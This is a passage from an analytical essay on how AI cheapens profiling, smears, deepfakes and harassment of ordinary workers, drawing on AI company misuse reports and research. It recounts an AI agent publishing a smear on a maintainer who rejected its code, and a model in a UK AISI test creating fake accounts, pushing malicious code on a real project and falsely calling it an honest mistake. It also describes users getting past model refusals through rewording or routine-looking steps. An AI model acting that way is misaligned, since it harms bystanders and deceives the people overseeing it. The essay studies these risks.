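The same run would be far cheaper in 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of a word). If "several thousand dollars" means $3,000 to $5,000, the run used roughly 1 to 1.7 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues price input to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, at about $0.63 per million. At that rate, processing the archive would cost about $630 to $1,040, or $4 to $7 per employee instead of $20 to $33. These figures are illustrative and ignore the cost of output, which is small when a model reads a lot and writes little. If one of today's small models can spot the affair, which seems likely, the cost could fall to about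 $100, or less than a dollar per employee.

The test is weaker evidence of how often such a search succeeds. The model found one affair among 150 people, and nobody knows how many other secrets it missed. The emails had also been public for more than twenty years, so they, or articles about them, may have been in the model's training data. A real attacker would first have to break into the mailboxes, and many inboxes today are much larger than those of the Enron employees, which averaged about 3,300 emails each.

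Attackers can find some leverage without hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts it banned, describes an operation aligned with the Chinese government that collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. The operator had Claude pick out people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause, and looked specifically for those with relatives still in Xinjiang. Those relatives give leverage to the Chinese state, which can send police to their door, but not to a private attacker such as a property developer. A private attacker will therefore get less out of the same dossier than a government would.

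### How governments already use it

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the best evidence of dossier-building outside the laboratory. It combines what the company saw on its own service with what the operators said about themselves, and its largest numbers are the least certain.

A single operator in China ran what was probably an intelligence desk for religious affairs. Anthropic saw the operator use Claude in four parallel lines of work to turn material in several languages into Chinese-language dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. Each dossier, whether on a cardinal or a private citizen, followed a template with headings for the target's China-related activities, scandals and *zhuāshǒu* ("grab handles"), a Communist Party term for exploitable leverage.

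Anthropic's overview also says that the desk replaced many teams of analysts and produced thousands of investigations a month. The detailed case study gives no count of investigations and does not explain how Anthropic knows who did the work before, so these figures deserve less weight than the description of the work. Anthropic inferred the link to the Chinese state, partly from the choice of targets and partly from one user's claim to be a state information security officer.

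The figure of 6,388 people profiled in one year comes from an Iranian security organisation's own account. Anthropic observed only that the organisation used Claude to build a front end for a surveillance case-management system and to analyse 155,216 tweets, which led to a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The organisation had seven departments, as well as offices across Iran's provinces, and could manage 6,388 profiles a year, or about 26 per working day, without AI. The claim may well be true, but it is not evidence of what AI made possible.

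A different operator linked to Iran comes closest to profiling in bulk. According to Anthropic, it started with an existing list of targets and ran an automated tool that gathered public information on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. That number is Anthropic's finding, not the operator's claim. Anthropic does not report how accurate the profiles were or whether anyone used them.

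In the report, Anthropic also linked one account with high confidence to officials of the Emirates, which had paid Alp Services millions for such work. The user had compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament, on prominent journalists, and on United Nations experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached anyone.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). This counts against the idea that cheap research has already brought in new kinds of victims. But nearly all of Anthropic's surveillance cases involve states, which could already afford analysts before AI. A company or a person with a grudge had much less labour available, so new kinds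 of victims would more likely appear first among their targets. Anthropic also sees only operators who use Claude and get caught.

### The price of researching 10,000 people

The table applies these rates to a profession of 10,000 members. All the totals are illustrative, and a dollar counts as roughly a euro.

| Task | Rate per person | Total for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile from name and employer (Chen and colleagues) | under $3 | under $30,000 |
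| Search for an anonymous account (Lermen and colleagues) | $1 to $4 | $10,000 to $40,000 |
| Half an hour of human checking per dossier | €17 | about €170,000 |
| Search of a stolen mailbox (Enron test, repriced) | $4 to $7 | $40,000 to $70,000 |

The first two rows together cost $40,000 to $70,000, less than Alp's lower figure of €95,000 for a single smear victim. At Alp's €4,000 per name, 10,000 names would have cost €40 million. This comparison slightly overstates AI's price advantage, because Alp's price also covered the smears and the $1 to $4 rate is for identifying the person behind an account, not for finding a named person's accounts. Even if the AI prices were ten times higher, the gap would still be very large.

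Checking is the largest item in the table. At about seven errors per dossier, 10,000 dossiers contain some 67,000 false statements. Chen and colleagues checked about 8,000 facts by hand for one version of their system, and they kept to 30 people because of the labour involved. An attacker can save money by checking only the one or two facts that a threat or smear will rely on. At two minutes per person, that takes about 330 hours and costs some €11,000. The attacker could also skip the checking and accept some blunders, or invent the damaging material instead of researching it.

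The model's fee also doesn't cover data that the attacker has to buy or steal. Home addresses and private phone numbers often come from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. At an illustrative price of $10 a person, they would add $100,000 and become the second-largest item. Stealing 10,000 mailboxes is harder to price. The attacker would have to break into each victim's mailbox or breach their employer, a serious crime that may bring in the police before the campaign begins. Gathering leverage from private messages in bulk is therefore realistic mainly for governments and for attackers who already hold stolen data. By contrast, almost anyone with a grievance and enough money to buy a car could research the inspectors' public lives.

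### What raises the cost

Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how fast outsiders can download user data, detect automated scraping, and restrict bulk exports. These measures work best against large-scale matching, because nobody can search 89,000 accounts without first obtaining their posts. They do much less against an agent that looks up one inspector at a time through an ordinary search engine.

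Removing individual pages can still help, because finding the right person through search was the hard part in Wen and Li's tests. Even the best system's search results included the right person for only 53 per cent of the interviews. When the right person did appear, the model named them correctly 91 per cent of the time. But three models also identified 15 to 28 per cent of the subjects without searching, from what they had learned in training, and deleting a page now would not prevent this.

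European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers use this right, with the agent's findings as evidence, and got the original pages and copies of them removed. Each victim has to make the effort to contact each publisher, while the attacker's software handles everyone in the same way. California's Delete Act reduces this imbalance by letting residents send a single request that reaches every registered data broker, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The Act does not cover information from public records, such as property registers, which are the source of many home addresses.

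Address-protection laws go further for a few occupations. In July 2020 a lawyer who had compiled a dossier on Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, shot and killed her son, Daniel Anderl, at her home. New Jersey then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses, and Congress passed similar protection for federal judges in 2022. Data brokers have challenged the New Jersey law on free-speech grounds. Some states also protect election workers, but a journal reviewer or a software maintainer usually has no such right. These laws also would not have helped the volunteer whose family home the agent inferred from posts about cafés.

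Model refusals are the cheapest defence, since the provider can apply them to every user at once, but models refuse inconsistently. When Chen and colleagues asked models for personal information without giving them web search, several refused at least 70 per cent of the time, but none refused with search switched on. Google's Deep Research refused every request, but the underlying Gemini model refused only 3 per cent of the time inside the researchers' agent, where each step looked like routine text processing. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 almost never refused to link records to a person, GPT-5 refused a quarter of the time in one condition, and no model refused when the request looked like ordinary data analysis.

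Anthropic found the same unevenness in real use. Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it produced one that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive questioning and close monitoring. A model can also withhold a name that its search has already found. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75 to 22 per cent, but in 37 per cent of the cases where a model then gave no name, the right one had already appeared in its search results.

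Stricter refusals also hinder legitimate users. According to *ToolSmith* (2026), a study of agents that search with text and images, GPT-5 scored below much smaller open models on some tests because it refused to identify even public figures whose details are widely available online.

Refusals and account bans don't stop attackers who run models on their own computers. Lermen points out in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary of the research for general readers, that users of open models can remove the safeguards and that nobody monitors what they do. These models are no longer a poor substitute, since two of the five most accurate systems in Wen and Li's tests, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, have downloadable weights. Klein told Axios that some operators moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for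 the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, but this did not affect the system because it runs on local models.

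## Tailored smears: cheap to write, harder to get believed

An attacker with a dossier still has to turn it into a story and get that story to people whose opinion matters to the victim. Language models have made the writing almost free. Finding readers who believe the story is still difficult, although a story that only a few people read can badly hurt some victims.

Unlike ordinary abuse, a tailored smear would make no sense with someone else's name in it. Any stranger can call a building inspector corrupt, but a tailored smear names the building, the developer and the holiday she took a month later. These details may all be true. An accurate exposé contains the same kind of detail, but a reporter would try to find out who paid for the holiday.

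### The price of the text

The closest thing to a measured price is for phishing emails written for one recipient. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used five models to turn 200 people's public Instagram posts into 17,916 emails, which they did not send. They put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. That looks a little low, since at the token prices they quote, GPT-4's emails would cost about $0.012 each on average. Either figure is far below the cost of the dossier, which is up to $3.

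A smear is longer than a phishing email. At the same token prices, writing a 1,100-word article costs about 5 cents, and having the model read a dossier of a few pages first costs about another 5 cents. Ten thousand such articles would cost roughly $1,000 (an illustrative figure).

The emails contained little about their targets. Each mentioned 17 to 50 people, places, organisations and the like, but only one or two of these came from the target's posts. The models supplied the rest, most of it invented. The Stasi's directive recommended a similar mixture of real and invented details. An attacker working this way needs only a small part of the dossier, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough.

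They also report "success rates" over 105 attempts per model, from 60 per cent for Gemma 7B, a small open model, to 94 per cent for GPT-4. These rates cannot be the share of people fooled, because nobody received the emails. A better indication of quality is a test in which 70 people rated how suspicious emails seemed on a five-point scale. Real phishing emails scored 4.44 and the AI-written ones 2.75. The people who saw the AI-written emails gave genuine office emails 3.11, so on average they found the fakes slightly less suspicious. But the raters were not the targets, so they would not have noticed a wrong detail about the target's life. The models were also old, and current ones probably write more convincingly.

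Phishing is an imperfect stand-in for smearing. A phishing email has to fool one person for the few seconds it takes to click a link, but a smear has to change what other people think of the victim, and it stays online while she and her friends point out its mistakes. On the other hand, a phisher gains nothing from an email the recipient sees through, whereas a victim who knows a smear is false still learns from it that somebody is after her.

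### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to the project, and Shambaugh closed the submission. Shambaugh (2026) explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the affair, that matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. He had found the improvement himself, and he says that writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The project sets such easy tasks aside so that beginners can learn from them.

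The agent replied in the discussion thread with a link to an article about him. It had gone through his past contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite. The article accused him of prejudice and claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had also searched the web for personal information, which it used to argue that he was "better than this", and it presented invented details as fact. A second article listed lessons from the dispute, including that "research is weaponizable".

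Shambaugh later reconstructed the timing from the agent's public activity on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. The agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which it worked at regular intervals day and night. It apologised within the same stretch and kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh at first called the attack "ineffectual", but in his second post he called it effective, because about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. Most came from places that linked directly to the agent's article, where people had not read his account or the original thread. The figure is his impression, not a count, but it suggests that a machine-written smear can persuade strangers who have heard only one side.

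The attack did not persuade the maintainers it was aimed at. They kept their policy and, after further discussion, decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone. Many readers probably heard of the article only because Shambaugh answered it. The programmer Simon Willison, for example, referred readers of his blog to Shambaugh's account and quoted the agent's comment from the thread (Willison, 2026). A victim who stays silent avoids giving an obscure smear more readers but leaves it as the only account of what happened.

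Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He already knew that an AI agent had written the angry 1,100-word article about him, so he did not take it for the work of an obsessive person who might come to his house. He had removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports, and he had several hours free that day to write a reply. An election clerk who found such an article about herself would probably assume a person had written it and wonder who.

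Press coverage then added new errors when the technology site Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it could not open the page. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* covered the retraction. Ars Technica admitted the fabrication and its reporter apologised. Readers could put pressure on Ars Technica because it had a reputation to protect, but they had no similar leverage over whoever was running the agent.

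### How far the agent acted alone

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to the statement Shambaugh reproduced in his fourth post, the operator set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own machines. The operator usually sent it messages of five to ten words, often telling it to answer people however it wanted. After the agent reported complaints about the article, the operator told it to "act more professional".

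The operator denies ordering the article or reading it before publication. One line of the statement says the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the denials around it suggest that a "not" is missing.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file. This agent's file included a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. If the file is genuine, producing a smear took no skill and almost no human time, and someone who wanted one could have got it by writing a sentence or two of instructions.

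Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human posed as an AI. He cites the speed of the research, the round-the-clock activity, the apology and the absence of further attacks as evidence that the agent acted without direction.

Most of this evidence shows that a machine wrote the text, but it is much less useful for judging whether somebody told it to. The operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and the only public record is of what the agent did on GitHub. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that it is trivial to get one to do it on command. It is even uncertain who wrote the personality file, because the agent could edit it and the operator does not know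 when the line about not backing down appeared. The 75 per cent figure is a guess, though a well-informed one by someone with good reason to look closely.

A smear costs about the same whether or not a person planned it, but only a planned one can be part of an intimidation campaign. Software that attacked everyone who rejected its code would frighten maintainers even without a planner, and they would clearly see that refusal led to punishment. This agent published no other attacks, so no such pattern exists yet.

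Accountability was also weak in this case. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing, and left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. The agent's account became inactive after he asked the operator to shut it down.

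### What happened to smears in the wild

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several well-funded, planned smear operations. In Malaysia, a platform that Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul sold election manipulation as a service. Its operators used Claude to produce dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude searched for evidence to support the allegations and found none. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse.

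The operation linked to the Emirates, which compiled files on European lawmakers, journalists and United Nations experts, had a more elaborate plan for delivery. It ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. It also wrote testimony that did not mention the Emirates for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure that researchers use for influence operations. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

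| Operation | Output | Reach according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | Invented dossiers, about 1,000 fake accounts, a fake news site | Category Two; no breakout into real communities |
| French advertising agency selling influence to clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Category Two; little engagement |
| Emirati operation | About 300 fake accounts, files on individuals, ghost-written testimony | Category Three; delivery of the files and testimony unconfirmed |
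| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | About 300 false stories attacking parties and protest leaders | Category Three; no sign of a wider audience |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Daily propaganda broadcasts | Category Four |

The Malaysian operators' dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one senior official's account. This is weak evidence of a real audience, because the platform let its users choose how many artificial views an account should receive.

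The broadcasts in the last row had the widest reach, and they went out on an established FM station. Anthropic found the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the content drew few or no real readers, and the exceptions spread through state media. For instance, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu before the 2025 election. The editor's material was published by Sputnik and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, which already had audiences. But Anthropic shut down some operations before they could build a following, so its cases probably understate what a smear can achieve if left alone.

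OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing posts within a single AI-written batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting accounts was probably a main reason. This was not an experiment, and the posts may have differed in other ways, but AI wrote all of them, so its involvement cannot explain the gap.

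An attacker without a popular account can pay to reach an audience. OpenAI also describes scammers in Cambodia who found victims through social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men with expensive tastes. At an illustrative $10 per thousand views, showing a smear five times to each of 20,000 people in an inspector's town would cost $1,000. That is several hundred times the price of the dossier and the article, and the payment leaves a trail. When a smear needs a public audience, delivery can therefore make up nearly all of the cost per target.

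Refusals by models made these campaigns somewhat harder to run. Claude at first refused to help with one of the Malaysian dossiers because it was material for political defamation, but the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. OpenAI's model refused to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister, but Chinese police apparently then ran the operation without it.

### When a few readers are enough

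A mid-level target, such as an inspector, seldom has a public reputation to destroy, but her income depends on her employer, perhaps a licensing board, and whoever considers her for her next job. Sending a letter to any of them costs almost nothing, and it would not register on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. The low reach of the operations in Anthropic's report should therefore give her little reassurance.

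The people closest to her are also the hardest to fool. Suppose her employer thinks a story about her is true with probability *p*, keeping her would cost *H* if it were, and replacing her would cost *R*. An employer who weighs these costs would dismiss her only if *pH* > *R*. If *H* were €50,000 and *R* €20,000, for example, the employer would have to think the story more than 40 per cent likely. The employer has also seen her work and can ask her about the story.

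For a recruiter choosing between strangers, *R* is only the difference in value between the smeared candidate and the next one. If that difference is €2,000, a 4 per cent chance that the story is true is enough to lose her the job. The recruiter may think the smear is almost certainly false, never mention it and hire someone else. Tailored smears should therefore do more damage to someone's chances of getting a new job, contract or loan than to the job she already has. Hazim Nada's trouble with his banks fits this, since a compliance officer can turn away a client without deciding whether he is guilty.

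Licensing boards are somewhere in between. A board that investigates properly will probably dismiss a false complaint, but the inspector still has to spend weeks answering it and may have to disclose it on her next application.

A recruiter who searches for someone's name can find a smear without anyone sending a letter. The French agency in Anthropic's report designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings. A planted page is more likely to be seen if the target is a clerk, whose name may otherwise appear only in a staff directory and the results of a charity run, than if the target is a president, who is named on millions of pages.

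Shambaugh also worries that an AI system screening job applicants might find the agent's article, take it at face value and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. He knows of no case where this has happened. When he asked chatbots to research the affair, they often broke off the conversation, which he attributed to safety filters. Commenters on his blog said instead that people had filled the agent's pages with a test phrase that makes Claude stop responding. If they are right, the refusals are not evidence of how a screening system would judge a smear. Such a system could still add to the danger because it can search for every applicant, including those a busy recruiter would never have looked up.

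A small audience is also easier to reach through someone it trusts. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition movement in exile. The operation had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts from a cloned account. His contacts apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The operation's impersonation accounts also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 people. The same method would work for spreading a rumour about a colleague.

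### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made with AI, that puts a real person's face or body into a sexual scene. It can harm the victim even if nobody believes it. Viewers who know it is fake have still seen it, and the victim has to go to work without knowing which of her colleagues have seen it.

In April 2018 the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub criticised politicians who had supported men accused of raping and murdering an eight-year-old girl. A pornographic video with Ayyub's face on another woman's body then spread across Indian phones and social media, and strangers posted her phone number. In a HuffPost essay that November, Ayyub wrote that the attack had put her in hospital with palpitations. She had stayed outspoken online through years of threats, but wrote that she now censored herself.

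Making such a video took some skill at the time. Apps can now produce such images from a single photograph for a few dollars or nothing, and a staff page usually has a photograph. In 2024 Channel 4 News in Britain found almost 4,000 famous people on the five most visited deepfake pornography sites, including its own presenter Cathy Newman. Most of those videos were probably not meant to silence anyone, but they show how little effort it now takes to make one. The victims are overwhelmingly women, so any profession attacked this way would lose women first.

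### Why the law struggles with unknown authors

A victim can sue for defamation if a story is false, it damages her reputation and someone was at fault in publishing it. Her claim will often fail if the smear uses selected true facts. In the United States, a private person usually has to show only that the publisher was careless, but under the much stricter standard from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, an official has to show that the publisher knew the story was false or did not care whether it was. Courts have applied that standard to police officers, so some inspectors may face it too.

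AI agents make fault harder to prove, because an operator who never read an article did not know it was false. But letting an agent publish unread articles about real people may itself be careless. Courts have decided few such cases. In 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. One reason was that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

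None of this helps a victim who has no one to sue. American law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post, so the victim has to ask a court to make the site hand over the author's details. Many courts first require evidence that the claim is serious. The details may lead only to a disposable email address or a company abroad. Anthropic could trace the Malaysian platform to Istanbul because it had the operators' account records, which a victim would not have. Nada could sue the Emirates because hackers had brought him Alp's files.

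Laws on sexual deepfakes avoid part of this problem. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, even if the author is never found. Prosecutors still need to find the author to secure a criminal penalty. The removal requirement does not cover copies already saved on people's phones or an invented story about a bribe.

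Even weak enforcement can cost an attacker more than the AI does. If a victim has one chance in a hundred of identifying the attacker and winning €50,000 (illustrative figures), the expected penalty is €500, more than a hundred times the price of a dossier and an article. A local property developer with assets to lose has to add that to the cost per target, while a foreign intelligence service can ignore it.

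Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable, tie them to the people who run them and require platforms to enforce this. If such rules raised the chance of identification to one in ten, the developer's expected penalty would rise to €5,000 per victim. But platforms would have to know who is behind each account, and a leak of those records would expose whistleblowers and others who stay anonymous for fear of retaliation.

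## Persistent harassment: what it takes to keep up pressure on many people

An attacker can publish a smear once and leave it online, but persistent harassment takes new work every week. Victims block senders, platforms remove accounts, and an employer who receives a complaint may write back with questions. Language models can do most of the writing, but the attacker still needs accounts to send it from, and a person still has to do any physical work, such as putting up posters in the victim's street.

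### Why duration matters

An election clerk who gets two hundred hateful messages in one day can turn off her phone and take the rest of the week off. If the messages keep coming for four months, she runs out of leave, and her friends and manager get tired of hearing about it. Rosemary Purcell and colleagues surveyed adults in the Australian state of Victoria for a 2004 study of stalking and found that harassment lasting longer than about two weeks tended to go on for months and did more psychological damage. Most of those victims faced a single pursuer, often someone they knew, so the two-week threshold may be different for an organised campaign.

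Persistent harassment also gives the victim a reason to give in, because it can stop on the day she resigns. Resigning after a smear is published does her little good, since nobody can fully take the smear back. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used the word "compellence" for pressure that keeps doing harm until the other side acts. If each week of harassment does the clerk harm *w*, she expects *n* more weeks of it, and giving in would do her harm *m*, she does better to give in when *nw* > *m*, however many weeks she has already endured.

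Her estimate of *n* depends on what it costs the attacker to continue. If the attacker pays staff to run the campaign, she can hope that the money will run out. If software does the work for a few cents a day, she can't count on that, and *n* may be large enough to make her give in even when *w* is small. But she must also believe that giving in would stop the harassment. An attacker who starts thousands of automated campaigns and never switches any off gives the victims no reason to comply.

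### How much of the work is routine

The best figures on how much labour it takes to stay in contact with targets come from fraud. In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend someone over weeks or months and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, many of them forced into the work by traffickers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff used scripts to make first contact and build trust. Senior staff then took over to extract the money.

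Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could do the scripted part. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a human operator and a model, believing both were people. They trusted the model more, and 46 per cent complied with it, compared with 18 per cent for the human operator. Those percentages represent roughly ten people and four, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but nothing in the results suggests the model was worse at the job.

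Scammers have so far automated only part of their conversations with targets. OpenAI found that scammers in Cambodia who advertised to Indonesian men used a chatbot for the first conversation, then passed each target to people who wrote with ChatGPT's help. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time.

An intimidator usually doesn't need the victim's trust, which should make harassment easier to automate than romance scams. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models play harasser and victim in conversations of up to ten turns. Without retraining to remove their safeguards, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced harassment in about 98 per cent of attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did so in 57 to 64 per cent. Both models are now old. The experiment is evidence that models will keep writing abuse, but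 because the victims were simulated, it doesn't show how a person would react.

Open abuse is also the easiest kind of harassment to filter. The three filters that Gressel and colleagues tried flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because the messages looked friendly. Such filters would probably also miss a polite complaint about an inspector, even if forty similar complaints had been sent about the same person.

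### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes in unusual detail harassment by a state that uses AI. It is based on the activity of a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had the model edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". OpenAI matched some of the claims to online activity. Many others are supported only by the user's own statements, and people who write status reports have reason to make their work sound impressive.

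According to one report, 300 operators worked in one province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user referred to over 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. In 2023, for example, operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. The user also claimed that the operators were behind a website that published private information about more than 20 dissidents.

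Some of the pressure came through people around the target. The user described how officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers reportedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures online as if someone else had put up the posters. Abroad, operators reportedly posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

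The effort had uneven results. The operation against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days, by the user's own count. OpenAI found copies of one of the operation's videos on YouTube, and none had more than four views. One unit counted over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3 per cent) received more than 300 shares or comments.

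The operators did better against Hui Bo, a dissident with about 11,000 followers on X. They claimed to have filed thousands of reports accusing him of breaking X's rules, and to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his. By 29 November 2025, X had restricted his account, and a search for his name brought up impostor accounts. OpenAI could not confirm that the reports caused the restriction. The user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped altogether. If that is true, it matters far more than the view counts, because harassment can silence its target even if nobody else reads it.

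Labour clearly still limits the offline work, since a model can't interrogate a suspect or put up a poster. It is harder to tell from a staff of hundreds whether labour also limits the online work. The user described systematic use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with models run on the teams' own computers. But the models named, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, date from 2024 and early 2025, and the user called some of this experimentation. Current agents are much better at running for days unattended. A police force that already employs 300 operators also has little reason to dismiss them once software can do part of their job.

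The case is therefore good evidence that a government added AI to an existing workforce, but it is little help in estimating how many people an attacker starting today would need. The writing probably already took little effort, which left staff more time for accounts, reports and visits, but nobody outside the operation knows how they divided their hours.

### An agent that would not give up

In July 2026 an AI agent did the online part of such work with no staff and without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models attack computer systems by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran seven models 122 times between 25 and 28 July, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In one run Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected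 organisations, failed to get the data by permitted means and turned to a real software project unconnected with the test. It submitted malicious code and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

An outside developer then read the code and warned that it was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts that the agent called the code an honest mistake and pretended to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. The agent also posted comments and sent emails to make the changes look safe, and stopped only when it reached its token limit. The technology site tbreak reported that the maintainer never accepted the code and that GitHub disabled the fake accounts. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that the episode caused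 no real-world harm.

The agent was trying to get its code accepted and relied on deception more than fear, so this was not an intimidation campaign. But it created identities, answered objections, adapted after exposure and tried again, all tasks that used to take up harassers' time. By contrast, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apologised within days.

In an unusual test setup, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Even so, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in only nine of 43 runs.

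*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. The researchers replayed the episode with simulated tools and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay they observed with all 16. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

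Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
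| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model reasoned in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic gives some of the credit to improved training, but Järviniemi and colleagues are not sure, because the newer models more often suspected they were being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 voiced this suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs. Either way, the improvement does more to prevent accidental campaigns than planned ones, because an intimidator can tell an open model to keep going and doesn't need one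 that does so unprompted.

### Death threats with the victim's face

In 2025 Caitlin Roper, an Australian campaigner with the group Collective Shout, received AI-made pictures showing her hanging from a noose and burning alive. The New York Times reported in October that the pictures included a blue floral dress she owns. X told her that some of the posts did not break its rules.

Such a picture isn't evidence that the sender is able or willing to hurt her, but she can't rule it out, and neither can the police until they identify the sender. Penney also expects personalised threats like this to chill people most. Roper's case shows that such threats exist, but nobody appears to have counted how many threats now use AI, so we don't know how common they are.

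### The attacker's minutes and the victim's hours

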